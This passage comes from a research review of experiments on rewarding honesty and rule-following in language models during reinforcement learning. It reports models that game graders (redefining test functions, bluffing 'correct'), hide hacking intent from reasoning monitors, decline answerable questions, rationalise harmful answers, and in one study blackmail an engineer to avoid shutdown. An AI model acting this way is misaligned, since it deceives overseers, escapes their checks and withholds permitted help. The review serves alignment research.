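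If the detector caught lies at random with probability *d*, a lie would earn 2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d* on average, so honesty would earn more if the detector caught more than a third of lies. But Llama-3.1-8B, trained with GRPO, lied in over 85% of its answers when the detector's catch rate was below roughly 70–75%. The catch rate was measured on lies written in advance, and the model learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector missed. When regularisation (the penalty for drifting from the original model) was weak, nearly every answer began with the same cautious phrase about initial reports and then gave a vague approximation of the facts.

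Training could still produce honest models when the detector caught more than about 90% of the lies, or when the penalty for drift was strong. Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers instead of their own lied in fewer than 25% of cases at realistic detection rates. That method is of little use for conflict environments that depend on reinforcement learning, where a model must produce and test its own answers.

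Wong and colleagues found the same weakness in a judge that reads only the answers. In their programming environment, the model could pass by redefining the function that runs the tests. A much larger model, Qwen3 235B, judged each answer against a general description of reward hacking, and flagged answers lost reward. Most of the ten training runs still ended in hacking. Compared with training without the judge, the share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed neatly labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. Both habits were only weakly associated with the judge missing a hack, so neither explains the failure by itself.

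The researchers then built artificial monitors by taking the correct verdicts and reversing some at random. These monitors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, suppressed hacking as well as or better than real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. For the 90% monitor, Wong and colleagues put the average reward at 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The environment gave 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 for passing the tests, and a penalty of 3 reproduces both figures. The monitor misses one hack in ten, so a hack gets 3.5 a tenth of the time and 0.5 otherwise, which averages 0.8. Honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time, for an average of 1.55, and false alarms reduce that by 0.3. The model can't improve on 0.8 by hacking in a different style, because random errors don't depend on style.

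Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better, but the model learned to evade the monitor more as the monitor's share of the reward grew. In the strongest setting, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only wrong answers. The judge with written rules may have the same problem, because its verdict has to make up most of the reward before an open failure earns more than a hack.

Penalising a model's stated intentions also risks teaching it to hide them. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported an early experiment in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*. As Cundy and Gleave describe it, a monitor read the model's written reasoning and penalised any plan to hack, and the reasoning changed until it no longer triggered the monitor. Wong and colleagues add that such penalties can fail to stop the hacking itself. The model would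 then still hack, but developers could no longer detect it from the reasoning. This is a difficulty for Riché and colleagues' argument from motives. Developers who want a model to act for good reasons can encourage those reasons through the prompt, but a grader that rewards good reasons in the text may only teach the model to write them.

Wong and colleagues cite later research by Drori and others (2026) in which a model also learned to hide its reasoning when training graded only its outputs. Hidden reasoning need not be permanent, though. The experiments in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started from a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects and obscure its reasons for doing so. At first, the model denied defects in 55.6% of cases, and a monitor caught 39.5% of its deceptive answers. After 700 steps of further training, the model denied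 defects in 24.5% of cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those denials.

### Evidence that a checker can test

Defenders of conflict environments can answer much of this objection by asking the model for evidence that doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. In the simplest case, the model reports a missing file and a program checks the folder. Dearnaley's two near-identical submissions provide this kind of evidence for a loophole. How much such evidence settles depends on the claim, as the following table shows.

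| Question for the grader | Evidence that could settle it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Is a file that the task needs missing? | A listing of the folder | Almost none |
| Could the agent reach data it had no right to? | The file or connection itself | Little |
| Does a test contradict the specification? | The relevant line beside the expected value | An unwritten rule may explain the test |
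| Does the grader have a loophole? | Two bad submissions, only one of which passes | Little for a program, more for a judge of essays |
| Does the code special-case a test? | New inputs, chosen after the agent submits | A special case that the new inputs don't reach |
| Is the task impossible? | One honest solution disproves it | The task may only be very hard |
| Did the model invent a fact? | A reliable source | Facts that no source covers |
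| Does a summary mislead by its emphasis? | The full results | Which results deserve emphasis |

An agent can prove that a program has a fault by demonstrating it, but it usually can't prove that a program has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied a reward that a model gets for declaring a program correct without proof, whether or not the program is correct, which encourages bluffing. Rewarding only proven faults avoids this problem, but then an honest agent that looks carefully and finds no faults gets no reward.

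Developers can look for a checker's weak points before training begins, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends. Its researchers searched for inputs that faulty checkers wrongly accepted in mathematics, programming and tool-use tasks. Such searches should catch weaknesses like the colon, but they are less likely to catch an argument that convinces a judge only in one particular task.

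### Stronger judges, people and debate

A stronger judge helps, though by less than its test scores suggest. Wong and colleagues tried four judges that performed about equally before training, and the more capable ones held up better during it. Of two further environments, one rewarded a medical chatbot for agreeing with patients' mistaken ideas about their diagnosis, and the other rewarded a model for packing biographies with detail, true or invented. In both, a better judge, a lower threshold for flagging answers and easier tasks together returned hacking to the level of models trained without the loophole. A naive judge had not reduced the invented details in the biographies. Principles that concern plain factual errors therefore look gradable, at least by a strong judge and for a small model.

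Using several judges gives less protection than you would expect from their number. After a model was trained against Qwen3 235B as the judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in the training fell by 30–34%. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges are equivalent to about two independent votes because they make the same mistakes. Dearnaley's committee of models with different prompts would have the same weakness.

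People make different mistakes from models, but they can check only a few cases. Suppose that 5% of tasks are flawed and the model reports every task as flawed. Of 1,000 reports, the judge in the example would accept 45 true ones and about 48 false ones, so a human expert who checked every accepted report would spend more than half the time on false alarms. If only suspicious cases go to a person, that person never sees the lies that the first checker doesn't flag. A random sample would include some of those lies.

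Occasional use of a perfect checker does not fully stop a model from exploiting a weakness it has found. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the experiment with the "python" trigger and related triggers, using a trusted checker at every tenth step turned a permanent stall in accuracy into a delay. Preventing a collapse took a trusted check at every second step, and the models still kept producing the trigger. Human verdicts also tend to arrive after the update they should have affected. Here too, Dearnaley would rather return to a saved copy of the model and correct the score than correct many past answers, because hacking tends to spread quickly once it starts.

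Debate, in which a judge hears a claim defended under questioning, could help a weak judge reach a sound verdict. Dearnaley, whose judges can question a copy of the reporting model, argues that checking a loophole is normally easier than finding one. This is convincing when the questions lead to something a program can run, but less so when they lead only to more argument, since Wong and colleagues' hacks already came with more explanation once a judge was reading them. The copy has also had the same training as the reporter, including any reward for persuading judges. Nobody has tested debate for this purpose in training.

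### Planted cases and what they can measure

Planted tasks with known answers let developers measure the judge as well as the model. If the judge rejects all 60 false reports that a model files on planted sound tasks, developers can be about 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 5% of such reports. The reports have to come from the current model, because the judge's error rates shift as the model learns. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

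The method suits principles that developers can test by setting up situations whose facts they know. If they delete a file, write a contradictory test or leave a known loophole open, they know what an honest agent should report. They can also plant a dataset whose main result is disappointing and check whether the model's summary admits it. But knowing the main result isn't enough to decide how to score a summary in which every sentence is true but the disappointing result first appears in the fourth paragraph, after three paragraphs on a minor success.

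Developers could replace that judgement with a rule that any judge can apply, for example that a summary must state the main result in its first sentence. Judges would then agree almost every time, and training against them would be harder to game. But the model would learn a rule about first sentences, which it could follow while misleading readers in the second sentence.

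## How large the payment for honesty has to be

Even with a checker that never makes a mistake, developers have to decide how large the reward for an honest answer should be. If it is too small, training favours bluffing, and if it is too large, the model may make false claims that look honest, such as reporting a fault in a sound test. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov looked for the range in between by training small models with many reward sizes. Their experiments concern only the size of the adherence reward and don't show whether a model that gives honest verdicts on these tasks would be honest elsewhere.

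### The break-even price

In one task, the model reads a Python function and its specification and decides whether the function is correct. One function should compute a term of an arithmetic progression, but the researchers have changed a constant in it. The model can answer "buggy" and supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. For example, when asked for the fifth term of the progression 1, 3, 5, ..., the function returns 7 instead of 9. A program confirms the counterexample by running both the faulty function and the original on that input.

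The model can also answer "correct". Tests can't prove that a function is correct, so this answer always earns the reward without being checked, even when the model is bluffing about a buggy function.

Let *b* be the reward for "correct", *r* the reward for "buggy" with a valid counterexample, and *p* the share of the model's counterexamples that are valid. An invalid counterexample earns nothing. On a buggy function, a bluff therefore earns *b* and an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. If a GRPO group of *n* answers contains *k* bluffs, subtracting the group's average reward gives these expected advantages:

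bluff: (*n* − *k*)/*n* × (*b* − *pr*)

honest attempt: *k*/*n* × (*pr* − *b*)

In every group that contains both kinds of answer, the update favours the honest attempt if *pr* is larger than *b* and the bluff if it is smaller. Honesty should survive when

*pr*/*b* > 1

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B started with a *p* of 0.735, and *b* was 0.3, so the reward for a valid counterexample had to exceed 0.3/0.735, or about 0.41, for honest attempts to earn more than bluffs on average. At a reward of 0.51, an honest attempt earns 0.375 on average, and *pr*/*b* is 1.25. In a group with five bluffs and three attempts, each attempt has an expected advantage of +0.047 and each bluff −0.028. At a reward of 0.388, an attempt averages 0.285, less than the 0.3 for a bluff, so bluffs have the positive advantage.

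The previous section's comparison between true reports and uncaught hacks has the same form.

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which changes the break-even threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov left this division out. When every honest attempt in a group succeeds and *r* is only slightly larger than *b*, the rewards barely differ, and dividing by their small spread turns a tiny difference into a large update. For one of their models, they calculated that the division would lower the threshold to a *pr*/*b* of 0.77, but they did not test this.

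### Seven tests of the threshold

The main experiments used logic puzzles written in a simple language called Datalog. Each puzzle lists facts and rules and asks whether a particular statement follows from them. The model can answer "derivable" and give a proof, or "underivable" and list everything that does follow. A checker can verify both kinds of evidence, but the researchers still gave a reward of 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof, so that it would stand in for the uncheckable answer "correct" in the coding task.

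They used puzzles with proofs two or three levels deep. For each depth, they trained one model directly and another after a preparatory phase that rewarded only valid evidence, which raised *p*. Two coding models and a mathematics task that allowed "I don't know" brought the total to seven conditions. They counted a run as surviving if the model ended with honest verdicts on at least 60% of the cases where it could have bluffed, and as collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. On the mathematics task, they measured the share of problems the model still answered instead.

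| Task and model | Starting *p* | Nearest *pr*/*b* at which every run collapsed | Nearest *pr*/*b* at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two levels, after preparation | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three levels, after preparation | 0.77 | None found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
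| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The formula has no constant fitted to the results, yet no run above 1 ended in collapse. It was less accurate near the threshold, where some runs slightly below 1 survived and the coding runs slightly above 1 fell almost to zero before they began to recover.

### A checker against a lottery

The runs that survived below 1 did so because the models improved. To show this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker in some runs with a lottery, which gave an honest verdict on an underivable puzzle the reward *r* with a probability equal to the starting *p*, whether or not the evidence was valid. The two rewards had the same expected value at the start, but only the checker rewarded better evidence.

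At a *pr*/*b* of 0.95 on the two-level puzzles, honesty fell and then recovered in all four runs with the checker, ending between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. At this ratio, an attempt had to succeed more than 81% of the time to earn more than bluffing. The models started at 77% and reached 86–87% after 160 training steps with the checker. Most of this gain came from getting better at solving the puzzles. Late in training, the models' attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than at the start, and only about one point of that came from attempting easier puzzles.

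The race in the title is between bluffs crowding out honest attempts and the remaining attempts getting better. If the success rate passes *b*/*r* before the attempts die out, honesty recovers. Close to the threshold, the result depends partly on chance, and at 0.93 one of two runs with the checker survived. Before three runs at 0.92 on the three-level puzzles had finished, the researchers recorded a forecast that each had a 4–13% chance of surviving. None did, but they ended at 20–47% honest, while the lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less.

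The success rate measures skill, so a model that is willing to report a bug but can't write a counterexample earns less reward than it would by bluffing. A larger reward for honesty, or practice at finding evidence, might do more for such a model's honesty than a better-worded principle.

### Why honesty falls before it rises

Half of the functions in the coding task are correct, and on those "correct" is the right answer. Training on them strengthens "correct" on the buggy functions too. The fuller condition for a training step to make the model more honest allows for this:

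*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + *κ*, where *κ* = *s* × (*W*ₒ*c*) / (*W*ₜ*b*)

The condition weights functions most heavily when the model still gives both verdicts on them, because a group of identical answers produces no update. If the model answers "buggy" with probability *h*, the function's weight is *h*(1 − *h*), which is 0.25 when the model is evenly split and 0 when it always gives the same answer.

| Term | Meaning | Value for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B before training |
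|---|---|---|
| *p̃* | Success rate of honest attempts, weighted towards buggy functions on which the model is undecided | 0.67 |
| *W*ₒ/*W*ₜ | Total weight of the correct functions, divided by that of the buggy ones | 1.04 |
| *c* | Reward the model loses by calling a correct function buggy | 0.3, the same as *b* |
| *s* | How far an update on a correct function moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy function | 0.89 |
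| *κ* | Extra margin that honesty needs at this stage of training | 0.92 |

An *s* of 0 would mean that the model learned about the two kinds of function separately, and an *s* of 1 that an update on either kind moved its verdict on buggy functions equally. This model's *s* was 0.89, so it hardly separated them. For honesty to rise from the first step, *r* had to be about 0.86, more than twice the break-even value of 0.41, which corresponds to a *pr*/*b* of about 2.1.

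The margin shrinks during training. Once the model reliably calls correct functions correct, the groups for those functions stop producing updates, and the simpler comparison between *pr* and *b* decides the outcome. In runs between the two thresholds, honesty therefore falls before it recovers. At a *pr*/*b* of 1.25, the share of buggy functions that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B called buggy fell from 66% to 0% within 30 steps and recovered to 39% by step 100. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 65% to 7% and reached 49% after 200 steps. A developer who stopped either run at step 40 would have wrongly concluded that the reward for honesty was too small.

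Removing the correct functions from training eliminated the dip but gave a worse result. In the one run of this kind, also at 1.25, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B called 92% of buggy functions buggy at step 10, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. By step 30 it also called every correct function buggy, though before training it had recognised 80% of them as correct. Developers who trained only on conflict environments would risk the same outcome.

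### When the price is too high

Updates also carry over in the other direction, from the buggy functions to the correct ones. If *pr*/*b* is too high, the update that teaches the model to report bugs outweighs the one that teaches it to recognise correct code. From measurements made before training, Bottman and Oblomkov estimated the ceiling on *pr*/*b* at about 2.15 to 2.2 for both coding models. They then trained each model once at 2 and once at 3. The table shows the final results, with results at some lower ratios for comparison.

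| *pr*/*b* | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: buggy functions called buggy | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: correct functions called correct | Phi-3.5-mini: buggy functions called buggy | Phi-3.5-mini: correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

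At a ratio of 3, the models found more bugs than at any lower ratio in the table, but they also called about half of the correct functions buggy. On an equal mix of buggy and correct functions, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's verdicts would have been right 73% of the time before training, about 77% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. Developers who measured only how often the model reported real bugs would have chosen the ratio of 3, the least accurate of these three versions.

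The ceiling is so close to the bar of 2.1 that almost no adherence reward made the two coding models more honest from the start without also increasing false accusations. The predicted ceiling was higher for the logic puzzles, at about 4. A valid proof there earned 1, compared with 0.6 for an unproved claim, so the models had a stronger incentive to give the right answer on derivable puzzles. They still did so on at least 97.5% of those puzzles at every adherence reward tested. Increasing the reward for honest work on sound tasks should therefore allow a higher adherence reward, although it also makes the early dip deeper.

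Unlike the false reports in the previous section, which a judge sometimes accepted, the false accusations here earned nothing, because no counterexample to a correct function can be valid. Answering "correct" would have earned 0.3. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute these accusations to carry-over between the two kinds of function, but a model that cared only about reward might also make them when it was unsure whether a function had a bug. At a *pr*/*b* of 3, accusing a function earns more on average than approving it whenever the chance of a bug is above one in three. In an equal mix, a model that couldn't tell the functions apart would gain by accusing all of them at any ratio above 2. That threshold is close to the predicted ceiling, so the runs at 2 and 3 don't show which explanation is right.

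Neither explanation fits a model that has learned the intended principle. Such a model would call a function correct whenever it thought a bug unlikely, regardless of the reward for reporting one. Carry-over fits the view that training teaches a narrower rule, something like "find fault". Gambling on an accusation fits a model that follows the rewards. The result also supports the sceptics' argument about graders, because this checker made no errors and the training still produced false reports.

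### Paying generously and then cutting the price

Because of the race, developers may be able to lower the payment eventually, an approach Bottman and Oblomkov call "generous, then cut". Developers first train with the checker and a payment that puts *pr*/*b* above 1, so that the model's success rate rises. They then measure the new success rate and cut the payment to a level that still keeps the ratio above 1 at that rate.

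On the two-level puzzles, the researchers trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised its success rate from 0.77 to 0.87. They then lowered the honesty reward so that the ratio was 1.06 for the improved model; it would have been 0.95 for the original. Bluffs reappeared, making up about 8% of answers on underivable puzzles for a while before becoming rarer again. The model stayed 89–99% honest, whereas models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering.

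The schedule mattered more on the three-level puzzles. The generous phase there was the preparatory training that rewarded only valid evidence, and it raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. With rewards set so that the original model's ratio was 0.92, the prepared model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs and ended at 78–82%. Models trained with those rewards from the start fell to 4–15% honest within 40 steps and ended at 20–47%.

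The check during the generous phase also mattered. When that phase used the lottery instead, the model's success rate stayed at 0.76. After the cut, its honesty rate fell to 29%, then recovered to 83% by the end.

The schedule has not been shown to work on code. A generous phase at a ratio of 3 would push the coding models over their ceiling. The preparatory phase wouldn't help either, because it rewards only proven verdicts, and on code the only verdict that can be proven is "buggy".

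### What a bluffing model still represents

A model that calls an underivable puzzle derivable may no longer be able to tell underivable puzzles from derivable ones, or it may still tell them apart and give the answer that earns more reward. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input, to the two-level model before reinforcement learning. They then applied the probe unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing.

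In the collapsed models, the probe still scored a random derivable puzzle above a random underivable one 92–99% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the scores of the underivable puzzles had all moved towards "derivable", so with its original cutoff the probe misclassified 55–98% of them. Training had changed the models' answers much more than their internal distinction between the two kinds of puzzle.

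This makes "bluffing" a fair description on these puzzles, and it suggests that developers might detect such a collapse from the network's internals. They would have to compare the scores with known cases, because the old cutoff no longer works. The evidence comes from one kind of probe on one small model and models derived from it.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Researchers have studied declining to answer longer than any other form of honesty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because most tests reward guessing. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so guessing can only raise the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, graded this way.

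They propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *λ*, then a model with a probability *q* of being right gains on average by answering when

*q* − (1 − *q*)*λ* > 0, that is, when *q* > *λ*/(1 + *λ*)

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970. A penalty of 9 means that a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

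The mathematics condition of *Honesty Is a Race* reverses the coding task: declining earns a certain reward and answering is the gamble, so the danger is that the model declines too often. The model started with an accuracy of 70.1%, which puts the break-even penalty for a wrong answer at 2.34. At a quarter of that penalty, the model declined 1–3% of the problems. At four times that penalty, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, it still answered 94%, because its accuracy rose past the new break-even level within 40 steps, with correct answers taking the place that valid counterexamples have in the coding task's race.

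Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can learn to decline questions it could answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions in which answering everything lost points on average. On 500 questions the model knew well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, though it was still right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. The median stayed at 1.000 in control runs that removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The penalties on hard questions therefore taught the model to decline the easy ones, much as rewards for finding bugs spilled over onto correct functions.

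The usual penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent models from falling silent. As a model answers less often, the updates from the reward and from the drift penalty both shrink towards zero, so neither gets it to answer again. A larger model stayed silent on the questions for about 6,000 updates before it recovered.

Another problem is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel out the size of the penalty. In a group of eight responses in which seven are "I don't know" and one is wrong, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A lone right answer gets +2.65. When few samples contain an answer, training thus teaches the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever penalty the developers chose. *KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) describes a related problem with a penalty of 1. In groups that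 contain only wrong answers and refusals, refusing always gets the higher advantage, and once every response is a refusal, the model stops learning.

Collapse can be avoided. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several models and datasets, adjusting the reward for declining gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and invented answers. Che and colleagues' theory requires a training mix in which answering everything loses points, and they built theirs to meet it.

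### Two ways to widen the safe range

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value *c* in between for a safe fallback. In a maze where an agent could try for the goal or walk to an easily reached safe square, the agent trained using GRPO with *c* at 0.4 learned to choose the safe square every time. With a closely related method, the fallback was almost never used when *c* was 0.1 and always used at every tested value from 0.3 upwards. A useful policy could emerge when *c* was lower than the agent's success rate, which is the same comparison Chow made.

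Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − *c*) log *p*ₛ + *c* log(1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₛ is the probability of success and *p*ₑ the probability of an error. The logarithm makes a success more valuable when successes are rare. Consider eight attempts with one success, five fallbacks and two errors, and a *c* of 0.4. Subtracting the average reward of 0.375 gives each fallback an advantage of +0.025, so ordinary training makes falling back more common even though the task is solvable. GracefulRL gives each fallback about −0.06 and the success about +0.54, leaving out a small smoothing term. If no attempt succeeds, it favours the fallback over the errors.

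On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, a model trained in this way and prompted to be cautious got 8.9% of problems wrong, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training. It solved 3.1 percentage points fewer problems than the ordinary model, which can't have solved more than about 21%, so the cautious model must have declined at least 73%.

The other remedy trains the model without the option to decline. The model answers every question and states its confidence, and the developers decide afterwards how much confidence an answer needs. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combined a score for correctness with the Brier score, which the appeal design also uses for forecasts. Che and colleagues recommend this approach, provided that correctness carries more weight than confidence. With the Brier score alone, a model that is right 40% of the time and states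 40% confidence earns 0.76 on average. A model that is always wrong and states 0% confidence earns 1, so training would reward a model for getting worse at hard questions.

With both scores, Che and colleagues' small model was confident enough to answer about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A version for faulty coding tasks might require the model to give, on every task, an implementation and the probability that the tests contradict the specification. The model would then lose reward for a confident false alarm on a sound task, and reporting would no longer be a separate act that it could overuse. None of these studies tested this.

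### Honest acts that nobody can certify

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters for 30 to 200 steps. Commercial models are far larger and train for far longer. Each coding result comes from a single run, as do many of the results that mark the thresholds. The formula requires the model's success rate, which changes during training, so developers would have to keep measuring it. It is unknown whether the same thresholds hold for larger models or open-ended tasks.

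The bigger restriction is that the honest verdict came with evidence a program could check. A research assistant that chooses not to exaggerate a weak result usually has no such evidence. If developers reward modest wording without checking whether it is warranted, modest wording earns a guaranteed reward, as "I don't know" does in the mathematics task, and the model may learn to understate strong results too.

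If a judge decides instead, *p* becomes the rate at which the judge accepts honest work, and the model can raise it by learning to persuade the judge. At a *pr*/*b* of 1.07, the lottery kept a model 87% honest even though the reward did not depend on the model's evidence. But the lottery gave rewards only on puzzles that really were underivable. A judge who could not tell when honesty called for an admission would also reward false admissions.

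## Whether rule-keeping learned in one setting holds in another

Bottman and Oblomkov tested their models on the same kinds of puzzles and functions used in training. An honest coding agent also has to keep the rule on tasks unlike any in its training, and after later training that rewards other things. The evidence on both points is mixed. In one experiment, rewarding good conduct in conversations about health made a model cheat less at programming. In another, a model that had learned never to game an evaluation began gaming coding tests once doing so earned reward.

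### Five rules for a small model

Khursheed and colleagues ran the experiment on coding tests with gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's openly released reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. They wrote a constitution of five rules. Three were never to game an evaluation, to be honest and to avoid harm. The other two were preferences for six cheeses common in America over six European ones, and for America over other countries. The original model already partly followed the first three rules but had neither preference, so the preferences gave a clearer measure of how much it had learned.

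The model first trained on 25 million tokens of synthetic documents about an assistant that follows the rules. It then trained on 5,104 example answers, about two-fifths of them to questions where a rule applied and the rest to mathematics and programming problems. Finally, it went through 60 steps of GRPO, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged answers to similar questions against the constitution.

After this character training, the model almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. It also hacked less on School of Reward Hacks, a set of 1,073 mostly written tasks whose prompts reveal an exploitable grading method, such as counting words like "grateful" in a thank-you note. But on Impossible-SWEbench, the part of ImpossibleBench that uses real software projects, the character-trained models hacked about as often as the original. So even before the models received any reward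 for cheating, they followed the rule against gaming evaluations more often on short written tasks but not on longer coding work.

### Rewarding hacks in coding tasks

The researchers then ran 50 steps of reinforcement learning, of 320 attempts each, on coding tasks that rewarded hacking. In some tasks, the agent had to rewrite part of a software library while the forbidden original was on the same machine. In others, it could read the test cases for a contest problem and sometimes edit them. Afterwards the researchers measured hacking on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by hacking. The prompt told the agent to stop if it found a faulty test, so it had an honest alternative to hacking.

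On Impossible-LiveCodeBench, which consists of short programming problems, the original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models learned to hack too. The researchers used two versions of the constitution here, one that presents the rules as binding because the constitution assigns them and one that derives the other rules from loyalty to America. Models trained on the first version hacked 52% of the time on average, and models trained on the second hacked 13%. Khursheed and colleagues consider this gap no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The average across the five usable runs was about 29%. Character training may have reduced hacking somewhat, but the runs vary too much to establish this.

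The researchers also tried to preserve the rule by training on it alongside the coding tasks. To each step they added 1,000 answers to constitution questions, some of them about not gaming a metric, and the judge rewarded answers that followed the constitution. These answers outnumbered the coding attempts three to one but made up only about a quarter of the text, because coding attempts are long. On ImpossibleBench, the models hacked at least as often as models whose extra questions were ordinary chat requests. The reward did strengthen the rule on School of Reward Hacks, where the tasks are short and written, like the constitution questions. There the two models hacked 26% and 24% of the time, compared with 37% for both when the extra questions were chat.

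After the hack training, the character-trained models still hacked about half as often as the original model on School of Reward Hacks, even without the extra questions. The training taught them to cheat in coding sessions but left much of their rule-keeping intact elsewhere.

Three Claude models monitored the transcripts, with thresholds set to wrongly flag 2% of honest passes. On Impossible-SWEbench, they caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. But on the 70 tasks that every model hacked, they caught both groups about equally often, so the difference came mostly from which tasks the models chose to hack. This pattern would appear if the character-trained models broke their rule only where the breach was debatable, but the tasks they hacked could also be hard to monitor for unrelated reasons.

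Khursheed and colleagues describe a related experiment by Colognese and Ward (2026), who gave models a pro-cheating, neutral or anti-cheating character through example answers and then rewarded hacking. Colognese and Ward concluded that character training can reduce hacking but can also make it harder to detect. The anti-cheating models that did learn to hack showed more motivated reasoning and left more of their hacks unmentioned in their reasoning.

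*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a rule stated only in the prompt also failed to hold during training. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute described several hacks to four openly available models and asked them not to use any. All four learned to use them in most of the training set-ups. Olmo 32B sometimes hacked while its reasoning described an honest attempt, and did so more often when training penalised drift from the original model more heavily.

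### Rewarding harmful answers

In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for breaking the rule against harm by answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain words. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new rewritten requests, up from 8%, while the character-trained models had reached 60%. After 120 steps the gap had almost closed, with the character-trained models at 85–91% and the original model at 92%.

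The delay seems to have come from something in the character training other than the rule against harm. After 60 steps, a model given the same training without that rule gave harmful answers 59% of the time, compared with 55–64% for the models that had learned the rule.

Continuing to reward the constitution slowed the rise in harmful answers further. In these runs, the constitution judge scored answers to some of the prompts that carried no reward for harm. The character-trained models gave harmful answers to 16–32% of the rewritten requests after 60 steps, but the rate kept climbing and averaged 65% after 120 steps. Here too, rewarding the rule on some prompts did not stop the models from breaking it on others that rewarded harm.

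By the end of training, the character-trained models still remembered their rules, but before 92% of their harmful answers they reasoned that the rules did not apply, for example by reclassifying the request as something the rule didn't cover. The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers, and it often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve. Howe and Carroll's models had reasoned in much the same way. Putting the constitution back into the prompt reduced harmful answers in all 12 runs where the researchers tried it, but most of the effect of the training remained. Because these arguments are visible in the reasoning, developers could use them as a warning that training is weakening a model's adherence to a rule.

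Both experiments used one small model and deliberately artificial rewards. Every coding task was hackable, and half of the requests in the harm experiment came in the rewarded form. Real training would oppose a rule less consistently, though it would also run far longer than 50 or 120 steps. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the main cause of misbehaviour in current models is probably the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. If that is right, commercial training already contains rewards of this kind unintentionally.

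### From conversation to action

The constitution questions were single messages, whereas the hackable coding tasks allowed up to 32 tool calls. The same divide appeared in Anthropic's own models in a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025). After learning to hack their training environments, the models misbehaved more widely, including by trying to sabotage safety work. Safety training on chat prompts made them behave well in chat tests, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

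Claude 4 models showed a similar gap without any deliberate training in hacking. In invented dilemmas, they sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversation without tools. Anthropic's shorter account of the same title describes a test of this explanation. Researchers ran a scaled-down version of the alignment training on a smaller model, and misconduct in the dilemmas fell only slightly before levelling off early.

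Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap, mostly by training on example answers. In the most obvious one, Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios much like the test dilemmas, and the researchers trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model avoided misconduct. This reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. The researchers then used prompts that drew out the model's ethical reasoning while it wrote the answers, and removed those prompts before training. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger training set of 85 million tokens.

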